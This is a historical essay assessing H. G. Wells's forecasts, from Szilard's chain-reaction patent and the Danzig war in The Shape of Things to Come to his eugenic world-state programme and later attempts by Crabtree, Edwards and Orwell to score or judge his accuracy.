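Szilard said that a newspaper report of a speech by Rutherford in September 1933 started him thinking. Rutherford had dismissed talk of getting industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard was crossing a London street when he realised that if some element gave out two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that people dispute exactly when Szilard had this idea, but agrees that it was more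 than five years before anyone discovered fission.

Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934. He wanted to keep it secret because he knew what a chain reaction would mean. "I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells", he said. The only way to keep the patent secret was to assign it to the government, so he gave it to the British Admiralty. He did not yet know which element would work. His first candidate, beryllium, was a mistake, and the Nuclear Museum notes that other parts of the patent were wrong too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

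A few weeks later Szilard heard about Hahn's discovery. In a draft titled *America 1938 through November 1940*, he recalled saying to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!" He reinstated the patent, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found that uranium gives out about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. That summer his worries about German access to uranium led to Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt.

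All these recollections date from about twenty years later, when Szilard already knew the outcome. If they are accurate, he learned from the novel what the physics might lead to, rather than the physics itself, and this made him secretive and then urgent. In the novel, Holsten similarly wonders whether a secret association of wise men should look after his discovery.

A forecast that comes true because people read it is better evidence of the forecaster's persuasiveness than of his foresight. Wells's novel may have helped American research start sooner, but the bomb did not depend on it, so he should lose little credit for this reason. Hahn and Strassmann were not following up Szilard's idea. Enrico Fermi's group in New York and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris independently found the neutrons released by fission, and Joliot published first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists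 in Britain, independently worked out that a bomb was feasible.

A stronger objection comes from the science fiction writer Langford (2005), who argues in *The History of Mr. Wells* that Wells merely dramatised a possibility that people had discussed widely since Einstein published his theory of relativity in 1905. Wells drew on research into radioactivity rather than relativity, but the idea was certainly not his own. Soddy had told an audience of military engineers in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth.

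People who discussed atomic energy disagreed about whether anyone would ever release it, and Rutherford, the leading expert, still doubted it in 1933. Wells was also unusual in working out what such a weapon would do to capitals, armies and governments. He deserves more credit for predicting those consequences than for predicting the bomb itself.

Szilard also seems to have shared Wells's politics. Richard Rhodes writes in *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of his history of the bomb, that Szilard had read *The Open Conspiracy*, Wells's 1928 plan for scientifically minded people to bring about a world commonwealth. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a long memorandum arguing that the danger of atomic attack made international control essential, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page.

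### War over Danzig

Wells described another world war in *The Shape of Things to Come* (Wells, 1933), published seven months after Hitler came to power. In the book, the Depression never ends, and war breaks out in January 1940 at Danzig, a mainly German city that the peace settlement of 1919 had separated from Germany. A Jewish commercial traveller from Poland is struggling with his false teeth at a train window when a young Nazi on the platform thinks he is making faces at his uniform. The Nazi shoots him, and the fighting spreads.

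The real war began on 1 September 1939, when Germany invaded Poland and a German warship opened fire on the Polish garrison at Danzig. Wells was right about the place and the first two countries to fight, and his date was only four months late. After that, his war differs much more from the real one.

| | *The Shape of Things to Come* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | an accidental quarrel | a planned German invasion |
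| Poland | fights Germany for years without a result | defeated in about five weeks |
| Britain | stays neutral | declares war on 3 September 1939 |
| United States and Japan | fight without a clear winner | Japan surrenders in 1945 |
| End | exhaustion in about 1950 | total defeat of Germany and Japan in 1945 |
| Afterwards | a pestilence, and the collapse of governments | recovery, and rivalry between two superpowers |

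The blog Raritania (2013) lists further parallels with the actual events. In Wells's forecast, Germany rearms openly as well as secretly, civilians show little enthusiasm for the war, and Italy expands in the Balkans. The blog also notes that Wells did not foresee the dominance of the United States and the Soviet Union. He expected armies to use a great deal of poison gas, but the European powers stockpiled it and did not use it against each other in battle.

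Danzig was a fairly obvious choice in 1933, because Germans of almost every party resented its loss. The date is more striking, but Wells did not explain how he arrived at it. The First World War began 42 years before the date his 1914 novel gave for a world war, and the Second began within months of the date in his 1933 book. One close date out of two is weak evidence that he could time a war. The 1933 book was almost entirely right about how the Second World War would start, but mostly wrong about its course and results.

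### The New Republic

In both books, war destroys the old governments and a world state replaces them. Wells had predicted something similar in *Anticipations*, which argued that politicians who depended on mass electorates would stir up patriotism to win votes and drift into wars they were not competent to fight. The country with the most engineers, doctors and other trained people would win. Such people would gradually find each other through a movement called the New Republic and make elected politicians irrelevant. Wells expected the movement to create a world state with one language and one system of law, though "probably only after a second century has passed", which means around 2100.

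He also wrote that the New Republic would make it "unpleasant and difficult" for people below a certain standard of efficiency to have children. He expected it to kill without hesitation people with hereditary diseases who had children against its rules. Wells said that it would not deal with people as races, but in the same passage he wrote of "swarms of black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who would not meet its needs, and concluded, "I take it they will have to go."

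Wells predicted that the new rulers would carry out this programme, and he also recommended it, saying that the world's purpose required it. Part of the forecast came true. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other American states followed. Nazi Germany sterilised some 400,000 people and murdered more than 200,000 who were disabled or mentally ill. But Wells had expected an enlightened world elite to adopt such policies permanently. Nation-states, including democracies, adopted them instead, and most gradually gave up compulsory sterilisation after 1945.

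Wells retreated from his earlier views on eugenics and race slowly and never completely. In 1904 he rejected the idea of breeding from the best people but still wanted to sterilise "failures". In *The Rights of Man* (1940) he opposed compulsory sterilisation, partly because genetics was too uncertain to justify it, but would still allow sterilisation for adults who wanted it. On race, he argued in *The Outline of History* (1920) that all races were more or less mixed, and in 1943 he attacked the South African government as a "petty white tyranny".

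### "The war that will end war"

When war broke out in August 1914, Wells called it "the war that will end war". *A Misfit in All Times* (2016), a study of his writing on war, argues that the phrase expressed his long-held view that a major war would bring down the nation-state and clear the way for a world state run by experts. It was also a war aim, since Wells wanted the Allies to defeat German militarism and then disarm. The prediction was wrong, and Langford notes that it later haunted Wells.

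By 1921 Wells had to explain why the world state had not appeared. In *The World Set Free*, kings and presidents meet at Brissago, in Switzerland, and agree to give up their sovereignty. In reality, governments set up the League of Nations, based in Geneva, without the United States or Russia, and Wells called its gestures "impotent". He wrote in his preface that perhaps "the disaster has not been vast enough yet". This answer protects his theory from almost any evidence, because he could say that any war that didn't lead to a world state was too small.

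Wells also kept changing his mind about who would build the world state. In 1901 it was engineers and doctors, and in 1914 an "epidemic of sanity" among rulers. In 1921 he saw real support for the idea only in the labour movement. In 1933 he gave the job to the technicians who run the world's aircraft and shipping. After the war and the pestilence, their Air and Sea Control is the only organisation still working, and it grows into a government through conferences at Basra, which Wells dated to 1965 and 1978. He was still arguing for a single world order in *The New World Order* (Wells, 1940). Since he found a new cause each time the old one failed but never changed the result, he probably believed in the world state for other reasons.

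The two world wars destroyed empires, and nation-states replaced them. The first war broke up the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires, and the second left Britain and France too weak to hold most of their colonies. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. Atomic weapons did not force governments to merge either. Nine countries have them, and each relies on the threat of retaliation to protect its independence.

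Wells's forecast about democracy looked much better in 1940 than it does now. Elected governments had fallen across Europe, but mostly to dictators and their parties rather than to engineers. Democracies helped win the war, and there are far more of them today than in 1901. Experts also have more power now, especially in central banks and regulatory agencies, but elected governments usually appoint them and can change their powers.

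Western Europe comes closest to what Wells expected. *Anticipations* suggested that its countries would draw together into a federation, and after two world wars they partly did. They began in 1952 with a step Wells might have advised, when six countries put their coal and steel industries under a High Authority of appointed officials led by the French planner Jean Monnet. The European Union that grew out of it has 27 members, a parliament, a court whose rulings bind national governments, and a currency that most members share. But its budget is only about one per cent of its members' income, and the members keep their own armies and can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

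There are worldwide bodies too. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common rules for international flights, much as Wells's Air and Sea Control does at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material. Wells was right that new technology would create problems no country could manage alone, and that the hope of a world order would spread after the First World War. He contributed to that hope himself, since many historians see his 1940 declaration of human rights as a forerunner of the United Nations declaration of 1948. But governments set up these organisations, pay for them and often ignore them. That is cooperation between sovereign states, which Wells had said could not last. The world state of *The Shape of Things to Come* did not arrive by the dates he gave, while the one in *Anticipations* is not due until about 2100.

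## How others have scored Wells and judged his method

### Wells marks his own work

In *What is Coming?*, Wells (1916) reviewed twenty years of his predictions before forecasting the next ten years. He claimed some successes, admitted "some clean misses", and said that his dates were usually wrong because he expected things too soon. For example, he had predicted a special motor road from London to Brighton before 1910, which was "still a dream". He had made the opposite error with aircraft, doubting that they could fight effectively before 1950. He did not describe his worse mistakes, explaining that he "prefers to count the hits".

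Wells misremembered both examples. In *Anticipations*, he gave the date 1910 for roads in America and Germany, but no date for the Brighton road. He wrote that an aeroplane would probably fly successfully by 1950, so as worded that prediction was not the error he later admitted. He was probably thinking of the gasbag battle that he set in 1950. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Predicting Future War* lists the aeroplane sentence among his best predictions.

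His list of hits is no more reliable. Wells could fairly claim to have predicted the trench deadlock, which he called one of his luckiest shots, though he had gone on to say that real wars would not look like that. In 1916 he also took credit for expecting a revival of Poland, which became independent in 1918. But he called himself fortunate in his estimate of the limitations of submarines too, when a German submarine had already sunk the liner *Lusitania* in eighteen minutes and the worst month for merchant ships was less than a year away. In the next sentence he boasted of doubting the value of battleships a year before Admiral Sir Percy Scott, who doubted them mainly because of submarines.

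In the same chapter, Wells ranked predictions by certainty, with the arrival of next Christmas and the tides of 1960 at the top. He placed two others a little lower, but "still at a very high level of certainty": that there would be improved aeroplanes in 1950, and that a through railway would link Constantinople to Bombay within half a century. The aeroplane prediction was almost bound to come true, but the railway prediction failed because the line had a gap in south-eastern Iran until 2009. He also thought that the war would hold up nearly all peacetime invention and that household equipment would be lucky to be as good in 1924 as it had been in 1914, but by 1924 British families were listening to the radio.

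In *What is Coming?*, a review in the Spectator in July 1916, the reviewer teased Wells for pointing out, "or should we say he rubs in", his former successes. The reviewer admitted that Wells's proofs were impressive but did not check them. The reviewer objected that Wells's view of marriage left human nature "wholly out of account", because he supposed that a few new customs and regulations could almost free women from maternal feeling. The review also quotes Wells's view that fear of a vengeful Germany would make war among the Allies unthinkable, but two of those allies, Italy and Japan, were at war with Britain by the end of 1941.

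### Two later counts

Many later writers have also focused on the predictions that came true. Smithsonian magazine's *The Many Futuristic Predictions of H.G. Wells That Came True* is one example. A list of successes shows that Wells was sometimes right, but not how often.

In a 2007 article in The Futurist, a magazine about forecasting, Paul Crabtree scored the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations*. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he judged about 80 per cent of them at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". Crabtree acknowledged that scoring them was difficult. Wells wrote continuous prose, so a scorer has to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins, and which are important enough to count. Many predictions are also worded as proposals or suppositions.

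The percentages come from what Crabtree called a detailed tabulation, but his article does not print it. He also does not say how many predictions he counted or what made one "extremely accurate", so readers cannot repeat the exercise. He does give a short verdict on each chapter, and together these list roughly fifteen hits, ten misses and one near miss, a success rate closer to 60 per cent than to 80. The full table presumably includes many smaller claims that did better. If so, the total depends on how much detail Wells supplied. For example, his predictions of motor trucks, motor buses and private cars count as three hits, which outnumber his single miss on the end of democracy.

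Crabtree marked some predictions generously. He thought an error of a half or a third was not bad when predicting a city's population a hundred years ahead. But he marked the aeroplane prediction harshly, taking Wells to mean that nobody would perfect the aeroplane until 1950 or even 2000.

His main criticisms concern things Wells left out. He thought the most glaring omission was women's work, since Wells seems never to have imagined that women might take jobs in nearly the same numbers as men. Wells also ignored the possible influence of Islam and other world faiths, and expected educated people to settle on something like Unitarianism, a liberal form of Christianity without the Trinity. Only the expectation about Unitarianism is a prediction that someone could mark wrong. A percentage of correct predictions excludes subjects he didn't address, so failing to foresee the growth in women's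 employment, one of the largest social changes of the century, doesn't lower Wells's score.

The journalist Gavin Edwards was less impressed. In about 2000 he wrote Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future*, which scores nine sets of predictions about the decades up to and around 2000.

| Forecast | Date | Edwards's score |
|---|---|---|
| David Croly, *Glimpses of the Future* | 1888 | 75% |
| John Naisbitt, *Megatrends* | 1982 | 60% |
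| H. G. Wells, *The Shape of Things to Come* | 1933 | 50% |
| *Star Trek*, original series | 1966–69 | 50% |
| Richard Rhodes, a *Playboy* article on the 1980s | 1980 | 49% |
| Jules Verne, *Paris in the Twentieth Century* | 1863 | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke, *Profiles of the Future* | 1963 | 39% |
| Robert Heinlein, "Where To?" | 1950 | 37% |
| "A Chronology of the Future", in *The Book of Predictions* | 1981 | 19% |

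Edwards marked leniently. He passed a prediction if it was mostly right, even with muddled details, or if it described what a technology would do but not how it would work. He therefore accepted the novel's Permanent Death Gas, which kills people for miles around and ruins the land, as a prediction of the atomic bomb. This is hard to defend, because Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel nineteen years earlier, so he meant the gas literally. Edwards also credited Wells with predicting the Cold War, although the novel has no rival superpowers.

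Even so, Wells got only half marks, because almost everything he dated after 1950 failed. He predicted a great landslide in London in 1968 and a revolt by sea pirates in 1985, and neither happened. Edwards blamed what he called the advocacy fallacy, the belief that the future will turn out as one wants. That explains why Wells predicted a world state, but it hardly explains the landslide. The predictions also failed because the book is a single story in which later events depend on earlier ones. Wells's airmen take over a world left in ruins by war, but real governments survived the war, so most of his predictions for the next hundred years failed.

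Croly, a New York newspaper editor, avoided this problem by making 53 separate predictions for readers to judge in 2000. Edwards judged 40 of them correct, including a world war started by Germany, votes for women, air travel and Britain's loss of India by 1950. Croly also expected the United States to conquer Canada and Mexico, but that mistake did not make his other predictions wrong.

The lowest score in the table, 19 per cent, belongs to a timeline that the editors of a popular 1981 book compiled from their favourite predictions. Edwards treated this score as a floor that any collection of plausible guesses might reach by luck. Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997), in *The Book of Predictions*, marked other parts of the same book and found no such fixed level. Seven psychics scored 6 per cent on 93 predictions, and seven experts scored 16 per cent on 51. Counting partial hits raised those scores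 to 14 and 35 per cent. The experts did better partly because they made fewer and more cautious predictions and kept to their own subjects. Wells's 50 per cent is well above all these figures, but the comparison would mean more if his predictions had been equally hard and the markers had used the same rules.

### Three predictions marked twice

The table shows how the scoring rules affect the results for three claims from *Anticipations*. The strict marker holds Wells to his wording, including dates and numbers. The lenient marker does not penalize predictions for coming true late, as Edwards might, and gives partial credit for a population figure that is wrong by half, as Crabtree was inclined to.

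| Claim | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| By 1910, America and Germany have thousands of miles of special motor roads | Miss | Hit |
| Very probably before 1950, someone flies an aeroplane and lands safely | Hit | Hit |
| London grows to well over twenty million people | Undecided, because Wells gave no date | Partial hit |

The same three sentences can score anything from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the marker. The strict marker counts one of the three as correct, or one of two if London is left out. The lenient marker counts all three as at least partly right. A third marker might treat 1950 as Wells's best guess, much as Wells himself did in 1916, and would then count none as correct.

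Assessments of other futurists can also differ widely. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his own predictions for 2009 correct, while Luu's *Futurist predictions*, a comparison of well-known futurists, gives him an accuracy of 7 per cent.

Forecasts are easier to mark when the forecaster lists them. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technologies they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed all hundred in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought his method reasonable enough that repeating the work would add little. Crabtree probably marked more leniently than Albright, because otherwise their figures would mean that Wells forecast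 a whole century better than two professionals forecast a third of one.

### The World Brain

Crabtree's count also has the problem that it sometimes credits Wells with predicting things he only recommended. According to Crabtree, Wells argued in *Anticipations* for an encyclopaedia of all human knowledge that everyone could use. Crabtree compared this to the World Wide Web and Wikipedia, and made Wikipedia part of his verdict of "a hit and a near miss" for the chapter on languages.

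Wells developed the idea in the lectures and articles he collected as *World Brain* (1938). He wanted a permanent staff of editors to gather, summarise and continually revise the world's knowledge, with leading authorities approving the text. Microfilm would let students anywhere project an exact copy of any book or document in their own rooms. He hoped that a shared body of facts would draw people's minds together and so help bring about world peace.

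The World Brain was a plan, so it was neither true nor false. If nobody had ever built an online encyclopaedia, nobody would now list the proposal among Wells's failed predictions. Counting such proposals only when something similar turns up makes him look more accurate than he was.

Wells did make one real forecast, that the whole human memory "probably in a short time will be" accessible to every individual. About three-quarters of the world's people now use the internet, but Wikipedia began 63 years after *World Brain* appeared, and volunteers write it rather than appointed experts. The forecast is a partial hit, because Wells was largely right about access but wrong about how soon it would come. His hope that common knowledge would produce common purposes has been fulfilled far less.

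### Verdicts on the method

Wells's biographers disagree less than they seem to, because they were judging different things. David C. Smith, in *H.G. Wells: Desperately Mortal* (1986), called the accuracy of Wells's predictions "certainly phenomenal". Michael Sherborne, in *H.G. Wells: Another Kind of Life* (2010), was judging the thought behind the predictions when he called *Anticipations* both the starting point and the lowest point of Wells's career as a social thinker. He held that nothing had damaged Wells's reputation more than the book's last chapter, with its plans for sterilisation and killing.

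The Washington Examiner's *Future Perfect* (1999) gives the book a similarly mixed review. It credits Wells with foreseeing the triumph of the car, central heating, electric stoves and a device in the corner of every home that would give out the news for people "to hear or ignore". But it describes the society he looked forward to as "a whole lot like Hitler's Germany", and claims support from George Orwell, who it says traced a fascist thread through Wells's work.

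In *Wells, Hitler and the World State* (1941), Orwell wrote that much of what Wells had worked for, such as planning, aeroplanes and state support for science, already existed in Nazi Germany, and that Wells could not understand how this had happened. According to Orwell, Wells equated science with common sense and saw history as a series of victories by scientific men over romantic ones. A warlord with a modern air force did not fit this view, so Wells decided that Hitler could not be very dangerous. Orwell thought Wells was "too sane to understand the modern world".

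Orwell's evidence was a set of newspaper articles from early 1941, in which Wells said that German air power was largely spent and that the German army was short of weapons and losing its discipline. By the time Orwell wrote, that army had overrun the Balkans, retaken eastern Libya and invaded Russia. Wells's short-range forecasts were badly wrong. Orwell made a smaller mistake in the other direction. He suggested that the German generals must have felt fairly sure of beating Russia within three months, and that their opinion was probably worth something. The generals failed to take Moscow, though Orwell had added that he did not know how the campaign would turn out.

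George Orwell's larger claim was that nationalism, religious bigotry and feudal loyalty are far stronger than what Wells called sanity. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, had already complained that *Anticipations* did not allow enough for human nature, and in 1916 The Spectator had made the same complaint about Wells's treatment of marriage. The survival of the nation-state supports all three critics. But the objection has limits, because Wells's best chapter, on suburbs, depends on what people want from a home, and his mistake about submarines was about engineering.

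Orwell also tried to explain Wells's successes. He wrote that "up to 1914 Wells was in the main a true prophet," and that Wells knew people would fly because he wanted to fly himself and so felt sure that research would continue. Edwards treats wishing as a source of error, but both could be right. If a forecaster wants a machine, other people probably want it too, and some of them will try to build it. Many people also wanted world peace, but no government could deliver it without giving up power. Flight is a poor example, however, because Wells expected so little of it in peacetime.

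The essay caused a quarrel between Orwell and Wells. According to Kultura Press' *Orwell's row with Wells* (2023), it came out after Orwell's wife had invited Wells to dinner but before the dinner took place. Wells particularly resented the suggestion by Orwell and others that he believed in inevitable progress. *Letters from Our Father* (Wagar, 1998), a review of Wells's published correspondence, describes two letters in which he answered by pointing to *The Time Machine*, his 1895 novel about the degeneration of the human race. In one, he complained to the editor of *The Listener* that the magazine had done him "a grave injury" by letting Orwell loose on him.

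Wells was right on that point, and Bowler (2019), in *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress*, also finds Wells's idea of a better future full of complications. In his last book, *Mind at the End of Its Tether* (1945), Wells came close to despair. But his reply does not answer Orwell's main charge, because a person can believe that civilisation may collapse and still underestimate Hitler.

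Wells attributed some of his errors to relying on "very generalised knowledge". In 1916 he contrasted himself with Clément Ader, a French engineer who had experimented with flying machines in the 1890s and later published a book on military aviation. Wells believed that Ader had foreseen everything airmen were doing in the war. He concluded that sustained research into a single question, especially a mechanical one, could do much better than his own broad surveys. Luu similarly finds that accurate modern forecasters study specific subjects in depth. The submarine passage fits this explanation, since any naval engineer could have corrected Wells's mistake about the crew's air.

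Some scholars defend Wells's method on other grounds. Bell (2017), in *Pragmatic Utopianism and Race*, treats him as a significant contributor to debates about the nature of social science. In a 1906 lecture, Wells argued that sociology should work by inventing utopias and criticising them exhaustively. On this view an imaginary society is a way of testing ideas and should not be scored against later events. This is a fair defence of *A Modern Utopia*, his 1905 book about an ideal world state, but it does not cover *Anticipations*, where he said that a world state would actually come. The British Academy's *We should remember HG Wells for his social predictions* calls this the prophecy he most wanted to come true, and notes that it remains unfulfilled.

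The historian W. Warren Wagar, one of Wells's strongest defenders, argued in *H.G. Wells and the Genesis of Future Studies* (1983) that Wells founded future studies, the academic study of possible futures. That would not make Wells's predictions accurate. Wagar also wrote that the racism and eugenics of *Anticipations* were there "in plain English" and that nobody had the right to pretend otherwise.

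Wagar also tried Wells's method. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wagar, W Warren* describes his *A Short History of the Future* (1989) as an update of *The Shape of Things to Come*. In Wagar's book, a third world war leads to a moderately socialist world state. He assumed that the Soviet Union would survive, and had to correct the later editions after it broke up in 1991.
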